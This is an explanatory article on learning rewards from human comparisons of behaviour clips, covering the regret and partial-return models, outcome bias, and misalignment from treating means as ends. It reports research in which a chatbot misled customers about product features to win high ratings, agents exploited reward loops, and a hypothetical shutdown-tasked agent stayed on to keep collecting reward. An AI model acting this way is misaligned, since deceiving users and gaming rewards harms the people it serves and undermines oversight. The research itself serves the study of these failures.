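|---|---|---|
| Best choice | Gamble | Play safe |
| Ranking by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Ranking by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

A rater who judges by partial return gives the same answers whether or not the gamble is worth taking, so no amount of data can reveal which is true. A rater who judges by regret ranks the gamble by its odds and ignores how it turned out, so her answers depend on whether taking it is the best choice.

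Change in expected return has the same weakness as partial return here. A win improves the learner's prospects and a loss worsens them, so this measure ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, for either prize. Because of this weakness, it matters more that the human data could not separate change in expected return from regret. If people judge by results, the identifiability proof does not apply to them in tasks that involve chance.

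Knox and colleagues relate the problem to the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Someone's ranking of guaranteed outcomes shows only their order. To learn how much better one outcome is than another, an observer needs to know how the person ranks gambles over those outcomes.

A learner can get the missing information from a rater's mistakes. Suppose she judges by partial return and is about as noisy as the delivery subjects, whose choices implied a weight of 0.34 for each dollar inside a clip. By the logistic rule, she would mistakenly pick the loss of 10 over the safe option 3.2 per cent of the time. She would mistakenly pick the safe option over the win 2.3 per cent of the time if the prize were 11, and 4.5 per cent if it were 9. The learner can therefore tell whether the prize is larger than the loss by checking which mistake is rarer.

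Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons can in this way be more informative than perfect ones, but caution that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. A rater who paid closer attention whenever a loss was at stake would make fewer mistakes about losses, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the loss was larger than the prize. Skalse and colleagues also consider asking for preferences between distributions of outcomes, which in this example would mean asking the rater directly whether she would take the gamble.

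Knox and colleagues ran simulations on small grids with one safe exit, worth 50, and one or more risky exits that paid either of two amounts with equal probability. They trained with each formula on 3,000 answers generated by that same formula. Regret led to near-optimal policies on every map. When a risky exit paid 1,000 or −50, and so was well worth taking, partial return failed on all ten maps, with or without noise in the answers. When it paid 100 or −1,000, partial return failed on all ten maps without noise and succeeded on all ten with it. Designers therefore cannot rely on noise to make partial return work.

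#### Clips that are too short

Partial return can mislead even when outcomes are certain. Suppose a robot can leave a room in one step through a door, for a reward of −10, or in two steps along a corridor. If each corridor step has a reward of −4, the corridor is better, with a return of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the door is better. A rater who compares single steps by partial return, again without mistakes, prefers any corridor step to the door in both cases, because each comparison includes only one of the two corridor steps.

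Two-step clips would solve this case, but a longer corridor recreates the problem. For any fixed clip length, Knox and colleagues can construct a task of this kind in which partial return fails.

Longer clips help in practice. Knox and colleagues generated answers without noise from each formula and varied clip length from 1 to 20 steps. Partial return produced clearly better policies as the clips grew longer, and at 20 steps it did about as well as regret, which did well at every length. Christiano and colleagues likewise found in their robotics tasks that the learner learned much more from people's comparisons of clips than from the same number of comparisons of single frames.

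With three-step clips on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, regret did better than partial return at every sample size when the same formula was used to generate the answers and to learn from them. After 30 answers, regret produced near-optimal policies on 83 maps and partial return on 73. After 3,000 answers, regret did so on 96 and partial return on 91. So most of these maps do not resemble the constructed counterexamples, and partial return usually works if the rater follows it faithfully.

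Knox and colleagues also used each formula to learn from the answers of a rater who followed the other one. Both did worse than with answers from a matching rater, but partial return did better with a regret-based rater than regret did with one who judged by partial return. Regret is the better choice if people come close to following it, but riskier otherwise.

#### Why single steps say nothing about the discount factor

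Under partial return, comparisons of single steps also don't show how much the rater cares about the future. The discount factor, γ, shrinks only the rewards after the first, and a one-step clip has only one reward, so γ cannot affect the rater's answers.

The discount factor γ can determine which behaviour is best even when it does not affect a rater's comparisons. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives nothing at first and 2 a step later. Waiting is worth 2γ, so it is better if γ is above 0.5. A rater who compares single steps by partial return prefers the step with reward 1 to the step with no reward, and prefers the step with reward 2 to both, whatever the value of γ.

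If she judges by regret, her answers depend on γ even when the clips have only one step. At γ = 0.4, waiting is worth 0.8, so waiting has a regret of 0.2 and she prefers the immediate reward. At γ = 0.6, waiting is worth 1.2, so taking the immediate reward has a regret of 0.2 and she prefers to wait.

A designer who assumes partial return and collects one-step comparisons therefore has to choose γ without evidence from the data. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that this applies to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where each comparison covers a single step.

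Longer clips can contain information about γ, but only if the formula includes it. Christiano and colleagues left γ out, which they say could be read as assuming that raters don't care when things happen within a clip. They then trained their Atari players with γ = 0.99, though this inconsistency probably matters little for clips of under two seconds.

For regret, the identifiability theorem covers an unknown γ as well as unknown rewards, but it assumes that the rater discounts the future by the same factor at every step. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that psychology and economics research has firmly established that people typically do not. In hyperbolic discounting, a popular alternative, a reward's value falls sharply over a short delay and then more and more slowly. If a rater judges regret this way, there may be no single γ that reproduces her answers, and the theorem no longer guarantees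 that the learner will find the behaviour she considers best.

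## Which future the rater has in mind

A clip usually ends before the task does, so a rater who cares about the outcome has to imagine the rest. She could imagine the learner making the best possible choices from then on, or behaving as it usually does. Regret is based on the first assumption and policy-relative advantage on the second.

The map with three routes hid this difference, because the learner had nothing left to decide once it had set out. Suppose instead that a robot can leave by a bridge or by the main road. The main road takes four steps at −1 each. The bridge takes one step and leads to a fork, where the correct turn reaches the goal in one more step and the wrong turn takes nine. At present the robot always turns the wrong way. A rater compares two one-step clips, one for each way of setting out:

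| What the rater expects at the fork | Bridge | Main road | Probability that she prefers the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct turn (best possible play) | −2 | −4 | 0.88 |
| The wrong turn (the robot's present habit) | −10 | −4 | 0.002 |
| Either turn, with equal probability | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |

She should prefer the bridge if she thinks the robot will choose correctly at the fork more than three times in four. Neither standard assumption has to match what she thinks, because she may be wrong about the robot's habits or believe that the bridge is closed.

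### What cancels in a comparison

Without chance or discounting, regret depends only on a clip's partial return, R, and the optimal values of its first and last states. Policy-relative advantage adds up in the same way, with V^π in place of V*:

Σ A^π(sₜ,aₜ) = R + V^π(end) − V^π(start)

When two clips begin in the same state, the start value appears in both scores and drops out of the difference:

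score₁ − score₂ = [R₁ + V(end₁)] − [R₂ + V(end₂)]

Each bracket is a bootstrapped return. Comparisons from a shared start therefore cannot show whether a rater judges by regret or by bootstrapped return with optimal values, however many of them she makes. They can still show whether V is closer to V* or to V^π, as the choice between the bridge and the main road does. (This assumes that she imagines the same behaviour after both clips. Some algorithms record which policy produced each one.)

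If the clips also end in the same state, the end values cancel too, and only R₁ − R₂ remains. Partial return, regret, policy-relative advantage and bootstrapped return then all predict the same choice, and the rater's beliefs about the future don't affect it. Such pairs therefore can't show which of these quantities people judge by, though they are useful for learning rewards.

The start value matters when the clips begin in different places. Suppose one van starts two steps from its destination and drives a step away, while another starts ten steps away and drives a step closer. Each step gives a reward of −1. The first van's bootstrapped return is −4 and the second's is −10, so a rater who judges by bootstrapped return almost certainly picks the first. But the first van has a regret of 2 and the second has none, so a rater who judges by regret picks the second with probability 0.88. The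 weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's choices in the delivery task fall between the two, and imply a probability of about 0.62 for the first van.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* allows the rater's forecast to be wrong. It scores a clip that ends in state s_T as

Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T)

where V is whatever later reward she expects from that state. In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step costs 1. One clip shows a single step to the left and the other shows two steps. A rater who thinks that the left side is a dead end may prefer the two steps. Another rater believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and she prefers the step to the left. Both want the same thing.

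Suppose the learner knows that the grid does not wrap around. If it assumes that the second rater also knows this and judges by regret, it can explain her choice only by concluding that she likes the left edge, so it gives that edge a large reward. If it instead assumes that she judges by bootstrapped return, it can explain the choice by a high V at the left edge, then discard V and keep the rewards. Clips that end in the same state help the learner separate rewards from V, because V cancels and the choice depends only on rewards.

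Marklund and Van Roy derive this result from two axioms:

1. A reward function can represent what the rater ultimately wants. It ranks endless futures, and gambles over them, as she does, by comparing their expected totals as the discount factor approaches 1.
2. She has one fixed picture of what happens after a clip, consisting of a policy and the rules of the world. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the gamble over futures that begins with that clip and continues according to her picture.

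The rater's picture of the future can be false. By the theorem, some pair of functions, r and V, then reproduces all her preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r ranks endless futures as she does.

The proof has to deal with totals that may be infinite. It subtracts the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run, r̄, and scores a clip as

Σ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − r̄] + V(s_T)

Here V is the expected sum of later rewards after the same subtraction. Her beliefs affect the score only through r̄ and V. The learner discards V, and subtracting the same r̄ from every reward cannot change how endless futures rank against each other. (In a task that can end early it could, unless the finished state counts as one more state with a reward of its own.)

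This argument holds only if r̄ is the same wherever a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume the rater believes that where the robot starts has no effect on how often it visits each state in the long run. A rater who thinks the robot could get permanently stuck in either of two rooms violates this assumption. The amount to subtract could then vary from state to state, and the learned rewards could reflect her beliefs.

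The model also assumes that the rater's picture of the environment doesn't change while she watches. But a clip of the robot bumping into the left wall should make her doubt that the grid wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to raters who are unsure and update their beliefs. The model further requires rewards to depend on states the rater can observe, so that she can judge to some extent whether the clip meets her goals.

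The general result uses clips of every length, so it does not contradict the finding that error-free comparisons of one-step clips by partial return cannot determine a gamble's value. If the gamble with a prize of 11 and a loss of 10 can be repeated, a clip with one win and one loss totals +1, compared with 0 for two safe rounds. With a prize of 9, it totals −1, so the rater prefers the safe rounds instead.

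Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered nearly the same rewards from both. When the two clips in each pair ended in different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many answers as the delivery experiment collected from people. Learning was slower when the simulated rater's V was larger, and faster when all clips ended in the same square.

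The protection against false beliefs depends on how the rater judges. The table summarises whether a learner with unlimited data, and correct knowledge of how the world works where it needs it, is sure to recover suitable rewards:

| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
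| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, partly because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is zero everywhere. But it does not help with a rater who compares each decision with a mistaken idea of the best one. If she believes the grid wraps around, she will approve when the robot at the left edge tries to go further left, and all three learners will treat her mistake as part of her goal. Marklund and Van Roy propose adding a separate term for the start state, which would let the model include regret in deterministic tasks.

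### A good decision with a bad result

Regret and change in expected return can disagree when chance is involved, as with the delivery van's random tunnels. The size of the disagreement is easy to calculate for a lottery ticket, another example Knox and colleagues mention. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000. The average winnings are 1, so buying a ticket loses 1 on average and the best choice is not to buy.

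| | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 1 | +998 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | 1 | −2 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ by luck, which is how much better a step turned out than the same action does on average:

luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a)

The winner's luck is +999 and each loser's is −1, which averages to zero. If people gave numerical marks by results, the average mark for buying would therefore still be right, at −1. Luck does not average out this way in comparisons, because they record only which clip the rater preferred, not by how much. If the ticket cost 1 and the prize were 2,000, buying would be the right decision, but a rater who judged by results without error would prefer the person who did not buy in 999 of every 1,000 pairs.

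*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, argue that the result is irrelevant to the quality of a decision if the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, so they told participants the odds. In one experiment, 40 people rated the quality of thinking behind choices between gambles, on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. The gamble was the better choice on expected value, since it was worth $240 on average. Participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

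Across the four pairs of this kind, a good result raised the rating by 9.91 points. The result of the option the man turned down also affected the rating. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 on average if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off. The average gap over four such pairs was 5.03. So some people compared the result with what would have happened otherwise, which is closer to the everyday meaning of regret than to the formula.

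In a further experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Losing with the unknown deck is a reason to switch and winning is a reason to stay, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

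Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of the original medical cases with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The drop was larger when the physician had decided (from 1.81 to 0.45) than when the patient had (from 1.76 to 0.90).

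Neither measure predicts both of those averages. Counting only years of life, the operation gains the patient five years if it works and loses him ten if it kills him, for an average gain of 3.8. Having it is the right decision, so its regret is zero either way, and ratings based on regret should have been equal. Compared with the average, success is 1.2 years better and death 13.8 years worse, so ratings based on results alone should have been harsh when the operation failed. Participants rated the decision lower when the patient died, but on average still considered it correct.

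Some people let results affect their ratings even though they think results should not count. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in their first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Most of the online participants thought that results should count. The 44 who chose one of the two answers against this gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

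Raters who compare clips side by side might be less affected, because they can see when two decisions are the same. When Baron and Hershey's first participants rated both versions of each case, they gave the same mark in 46 per cent of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* also notes that the bias is smaller when the same people judge both results. The bias can still be substantial. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, it appeared in all four dilemmas when 46 people judged parents' decisions with both good and bad results.

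These experiments used written stories about people, so they are only indirect evidence about clips of a learning machine, but they make it doubtful that raters will follow regret in tasks involving chance, which the delivery experiment could not test. Clips also rarely show the odds. A rater who watches a van leave a tunnel beside a sheep may reasonably conclude that the tunnel is dangerous, and Baron and Hershey accept that results are useful evidence when the judge knows less than the decision maker. The rater may also exaggerate how predictable the result was, which is called hindsight bias. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch describe outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects on how people evaluate decisions.

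### Ratings before and after the purchase

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise customers on purchases. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, she has to predict how well the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she expects the *foresight value*. The chatbot can raise it without helping her, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks.

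They scored the customer's real benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. They trained one version of the chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, and another on judgements made after the judge had learned what the customer bought and whether it met her requirement.

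A large language model stood in for the human judge during training. In a check on ten scenarios, it always chose the same shop as the majority of the 30 people who judged each scenario. With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real benefit to its simulated customers fell to −0.71. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the benefit was 0.18.

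Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot in a simulated shop. Participants rated the service twice, and those who had bought something learned before the second rating whether it met their requirement:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
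| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot's ratings fell by more than a point although the conversation was the same, which is good evidence that the earlier ratings depended on a forecast. Those earlier ratings also had no significant correlation with the real benefit (p = 0.47), whereas the second chatbot's did. But participants learned that the product was wrong at the same time as they learned that the chatbot had misled them, so some of the drop may have been a reaction to the false answer itself.

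A bootstrapped-return model would not solve this problem. It treats V as a fixed function of where the clip ends, whereas the chatbot changes the customer's forecast by what it tells her. And if all the benefit comes after the purchase, the conversation contains no reward for the model to separate from the forecast. Showing the outcome extends the clip until the reward is inside it. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps, the future she still cannot see changes the difference between two scores by at most

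γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 if she sees no further steps, about 1.1 after 20 and 0.05 after 50.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the method uses a model to simulate them. The simulation has to be independent of the chatbot's claims so that its errors don't reward the chatbot for misleading people. In one test, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, smaller model, and the real benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A single simulated outcome could be lucky or unlucky, but the method samples repeatedly, so luck tends to average out.

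Seeing how a purchase turned out does not tell a customer whether she could have done better. In one failure case from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two of the three models had, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on outcomes mentioned only the $950 model, and she bought it. It met her requirement, so the outcome she saw gave her no reason to complain. They also tested a version that reveals the full information, which would have shown her the cheaper model.

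## What is learned when a judgement of decisions is optimised as reward

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that raters judge by partial return, but the delivery experiment suggests that people judge by something closer to regret. These algorithms look for rewards that explain the raters' answers, although the raters did not base their answers on rewards alone. Knox and colleagues (2023) worked out what the algorithms learn instead, and why systems built on this mistaken assumption often perform well anyway.

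### One fitting procedure, two meanings

Both preference models give each step of a clip a score, g, add up the scores, and put the totals into the logistic rule. The score is the step's reward if raters judge by partial return, and its optimal advantage, A*, if they judge by regret. Both models fit g to the raters' answers in the same way. So when raters judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return learns an estimate of A*, written Â*, and its designer mistakes this estimate for a reward function.

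Mistaking advantages for rewards first matters when the agent has to act. A designer who knows that the scores are advantages can have the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state, while one who believes they are rewards runs a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the behaviour with the highest total score. On the map with three routes, both agents take the direct route. Knox and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree in every task, as long as the advantages are exact.

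(The regret-based algorithm in the delivery experiment did neither. It searched for a reward function, so its output really was one.)

### Why exact advantages can serve as rewards

Optimal advantages are never above zero, so an agent that collects them as rewards can never total more than zero, but it can always get exactly zero by taking the best action each time. The highest achievable value of every state is then zero, so nothing that happens after the current step adds to an action's value:

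Q(s,a) = A*(s,a) + γ · 0 = A*(s,a)

The action with the best immediate score also has the best long-run total, and the optimal policies are the same as under the true rewards. With one-step comparisons by partial return, a designer has to choose the discount factor, γ, without evidence, but here any choice leads to the same policies.

Knox and colleagues connect this result to *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Shaping adds hints to a reward function so that an agent learns faster. In the potential-based version, the designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

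r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses it when it leaves. Without discounting, these gains and losses cancel around any loop, so the agent can't collect extra reward by going in circles. Ng and his co-authors suggested the optimal state value, V*, as an especially good potential. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for an action is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is A*(s,a). A person who judges by regret therefore gives the learner a reward function that is already well shaped.

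Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 randomly generated grids. It learned fastest when the exact A* served as the reward, more slowly with an estimate fitted to 100,000 error-free answers, and slowest with the task's true rewards (p < 0.00003 for both differences). The setup somewhat favoured the advantage functions. The researchers tuned Q-learning's settings on learned advantage functions that they knew could produce optimal behaviour. They also started all of its estimates at zero, which is the correct value of every state when A* is the reward. Even when it is fast, this learning is unnecessary, because an agent could act on the scores directly.

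The baseline doesn't have to be the best possible behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy prove a similar result for advantages over any fixed policy, written π̄ here. If these advantages serve as rewards, a learner that follows policy π has the value

V^π(s) − V^π̄(s)

The second term is the same whatever the learner does, so it does not change the order of the policies. For the learner that always goes through the mud on the map, the first steps of the three routes have advantages of +8, +6 and 0 over its behaviour. All later steps have an advantage of zero because they involve no choice. The totals of 8, 6 and 0 are the true returns of −2, −4 and −10 with 10 added to each.

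This protection requires a fixed baseline, so it does not cover a collection of old ratings from a rater whose baseline has changed. The rater must also be right about how the world works, or her advantages may rank policies correctly only for the world she imagines.

### A constant that comparisons leave open

In practice the agent has an estimate of A*, and more data does not reduce one kind of error in it. Suppose the fitted function adds the same constant, c, to the score of every step. In a comparison of two three-step clips, both totals rise by 3c and the difference stays the same. The logistic rule therefore predicts the same answers for any value of c, so c cannot be estimated from the answers.

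The constant doesn't affect an agent that takes the highest-scoring action, since all the actions in a state gain c. But an agent that maximises the total gains c for every step it spends in the task. If each step has a true reward of −1, a loop of n steps now totals

n(c − 1)

This is true whether the fitted function was originally the reward or A*, because the state values cancel around a loop. When c is above 1, the loop's total is positive, so the agent repeats it forever instead of finishing. Trainers who are biased towards praise also create reward cycles, but this one comes from the fitting procedure and occurs even when the trainer is unbiased.

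The constant can also do harm where there are no loops. On the map with three routes, the optimal advantages add up to 0 for the direct route, −2 for the detour and −8 for the mud. Adding the constant c at each step changes these totals to 2c, 4c − 2 and 2c − 8. When c is above 1, the agent takes the detour because it has more steps.

If c is too low, the agent puts too much weight on ending the task quickly. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from its goal and one step from a pit that gives a reward of −50 and ends the task. Walking to the goal returns −20, so it is much better than the pit. When c is added to the reward at each step, the walk returns −20 + 20c and the pit returns −50 + c. If c is below about −1.6, the pit has the higher return and the robot jumps into it.

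Knox and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that an algorithm that searches for rewards and calculates regret from them does not have this problem. A constant large enough to change which actions are best also changes which clips have the least regret, so the algorithm would predict different answers and the data can rule that constant out. This helps explain why only partial return failed on the first round of answers in the delivery experiment.

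#### Steps after the end

Knox and colleagues partly fix the partial-return algorithm by treating the end of the task as a state where the agent stays forever with reward fixed at zero, and by including clips that run past the end. Suppose one clip shows a robot reaching its goal in one step and then doing nothing for two steps, while another shows a robot elsewhere taking three steps along the best route. A rater who judges by regret finds no mistake in either clip, so she is indifferent. Adding a constant c to the reward for each step before the task ends raises the first clip's total by c and the second's by 3c, so the algorithm predicts indifference only if c is zero.

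In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, the partial-return algorithm performed worse when the data had no clips that ended early, whereas the regret-based algorithm performed about the same. In a 2023 study of 30 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that adding steps after the end of an episode moved the best estimated score in each state closer to zero, its correct value. More data moved it closer still, but never all the way. Agents that used the scores as a reward performed poorly without the added steps, but agents that acted directly on the scores did not need them.

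The remedy also assumes that people place no value on time after the episode ends. But a rater may want the robot to finish so that it can do other useful work, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of zero for that time would not then fit her answers.

A more direct solution is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores exactly zero. On 90 small grids, agents that used the adjusted scores as rewards performed the same as agents that took the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues advise against the adjustment because it could change the best policy if people had in fact judged by partial return. On the map, for instance, the step through the mud is the only action available at its square. If the scores were plain rewards, the adjustment would raise that step from −9 to 0 and erase the penalty for mud.

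Other researchers have dealt with the constant c by normalising the learned rewards, confining them to a fixed range, or penalising large values during fitting. Each method settles on some value of c, and Knox and colleagues object that the papers describing these methods don't discuss what choosing that value assumes about the raters' goals. Researchers also commonly make every run the same length, so that the constant adds the same amount to every policy. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers may have adopted this practice partly because partial return did so badly without it.

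### What the best loop predicts

Errors in Â* also differ from state to state, so an agent can face a profitable loop in one part of a task even if the average error is small. Knox and colleagues therefore looked at the loop with the highest total under Â*. In a task without chance or discounting, the sign of that total determines whether the agent ever finishes:

- If the total is positive, the agent never ends the task, because it can earn an unlimited amount by repeating the loop.
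- If the total is negative, the agent always ends the task, because carrying on forever would cost it an unlimited amount.

Using the estimate as a reward should therefore do harm when it pushes the agent in the wrong direction, for example by keeping the agent away from a goal it should reach. It can even help when it pushes the agent in the right direction and the scores themselves would have misled the agent.

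The researchers compared the two uses of Â* on 90 grids, each three or five squares high and one or two wide. In 60 of them, the best policy ended the task. In the other 30, each ordinary step had a reward of +1, so the best policy was to keep moving forever. Simulated raters judged clips of one or two steps by regret, with or without noise, and gave 10, 100 or 1,000 answers. Testing every combination of these settings on every grid took 1,080 runs.

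In 1,005 of those runs, it made no difference whether the agent used the estimate as a reward or acted on it directly. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better. In the two exceptions, both agents were close to optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these worlds, and when it did matter, the cause was a bias towards or against finishing. Knox and colleagues arrived at the prediction by studying the same 90 grids, so it was not tested independently, but the argument behind it is strong enough that this is a minor worry. A bigger limitation is that nobody knows what makes the best loop positive or negative. A researcher can check every loop on a grid of ten squares but not in a large task. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias about finishing often remains even with steps after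 the end, and that their results don't justify trusting the partial-return assumption.

### Means rewarded as ends

All of these results assume that raters judge by regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the same partial-return algorithm with a rater who judges by bootstrapped return, and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. This rater favours clips that end in promising states, and the algorithm rewards those states as if she valued them for their own sake.

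One example of the problem is a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them for her health, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that infers she enjoys vegetables would serve her more of them.

It might seem that rewarding useful intermediate steps only gives the agent hints, as shaping does. Marklund and colleagues disprove this with an example that has three states:

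| State | Reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to leave for the intermediate state, which works with a small probability ε |
| Intermediate state | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | M | Return to the common state |

The task never ends, and the agent should maximise its average reward per step. Its best policy is always to move on. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state, which gives an average reward of −1. Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment.

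With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers used to draw the example, the best policy has an average reward of 1.12 per step. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. An agent that receives these values as its rewards gets 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state. If it keeps going to the goal, it averages 2.1 per step, because it spends about 15 steps in the common state after each visit. It therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step forever.

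#### How much confusion is too much

A learned reward function might mix up reward and value only slightly. Marklund and colleagues describe the extent of the mixture by a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β) r + β V*

They prove that in this example any fixed amount of mixing, however small, leads to severe misalignment if the goal's reward M is large enough and the probability ε is small enough. M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means a reward above 900 and a probability below 1 in 30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 the agent gets stuck once β is above about 0.13.

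Their second theorem gives conditions under which a standard algorithm reaches full confusion (β = 1). The raters compare two single steps that begin in the same state. They judge by bootstrapped return, so the reward at the shared start cancels and their choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The algorithm assumes that they judge by partial return and assigns each state a reward. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or indirectly, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant.

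When the values are the optimal ones, the agent in the three-state example then gets stuck whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For ε = 1/15, this limit is only about 1.08, so a goal worth slightly more than the cost of reaching it is enough.

With other kinds of comparison, the learned rewards depend on which pairs the raters see. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* gives a case where one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a value of 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with a value of −1. The rater usually prefers the clip of the first action, since its bootstrapped return is 1 and the other's is −0.5. If the data include this pair often enough, the algorithm learns a higher reward for the first action, even though the rater's forecast was correct. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the rewards learned from them should mix reward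 and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but their theorem covers only single steps.

#### Where to expect the trap

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task vulnerable. The task has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often. It also has states that the agent can visit often and that lead to high rewards later, but whose own reward is well below average. They have not proved that these properties cause problems in general, and they concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

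Their best evidence from a complex environment comes from Atari games in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key and then complete the level, which ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

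The ladder fits the theory well, since the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but can complete the level only once. But we can't tell from the behaviour alone what the raters were judging, and an ordinary error in the learned rewards could cause the same behaviour. Marklund and colleagues themselves attribute part of the Private Eye agent's behaviour to a different error. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned function also rewarded near misses.

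They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, a patient resists a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. If the AI learns its rewards from comparisons of therapy transcripts, it may receive a reward for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by completing the treatment. A responsible provider would notice and correct this, but the AI might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

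In another hypothetical case, an agent's task is to shut itself down. If the learned function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent can keep collecting those rewards only while it stays on.

### The value of the starting point

The two papers disagree because their raters' scores differ by one term, the value of the state where a step begins. Both raters count the value of the state the step leads to, but only the one who judges by regret subtracts that term. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the regret rater scores a single step by its optimal advantage, A*, while a rater who judges by bootstrapped return with optimal values scores it by its action value, Q*.

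A small invented example shows the effect. Reaching the goal has a reward of 10 and ends the task, and every other step has a reward of −1. A robot stands one step from the goal. It can finish, or it can step back and then forward again:

| Step | True reward | Action value, Q* | Optimal advantage, A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish from one step away | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Step back from one step away | −1 | 8 | −2 |
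| Step forward from two steps away | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Total for stepping back and forward | −2 | 17 | −2 |

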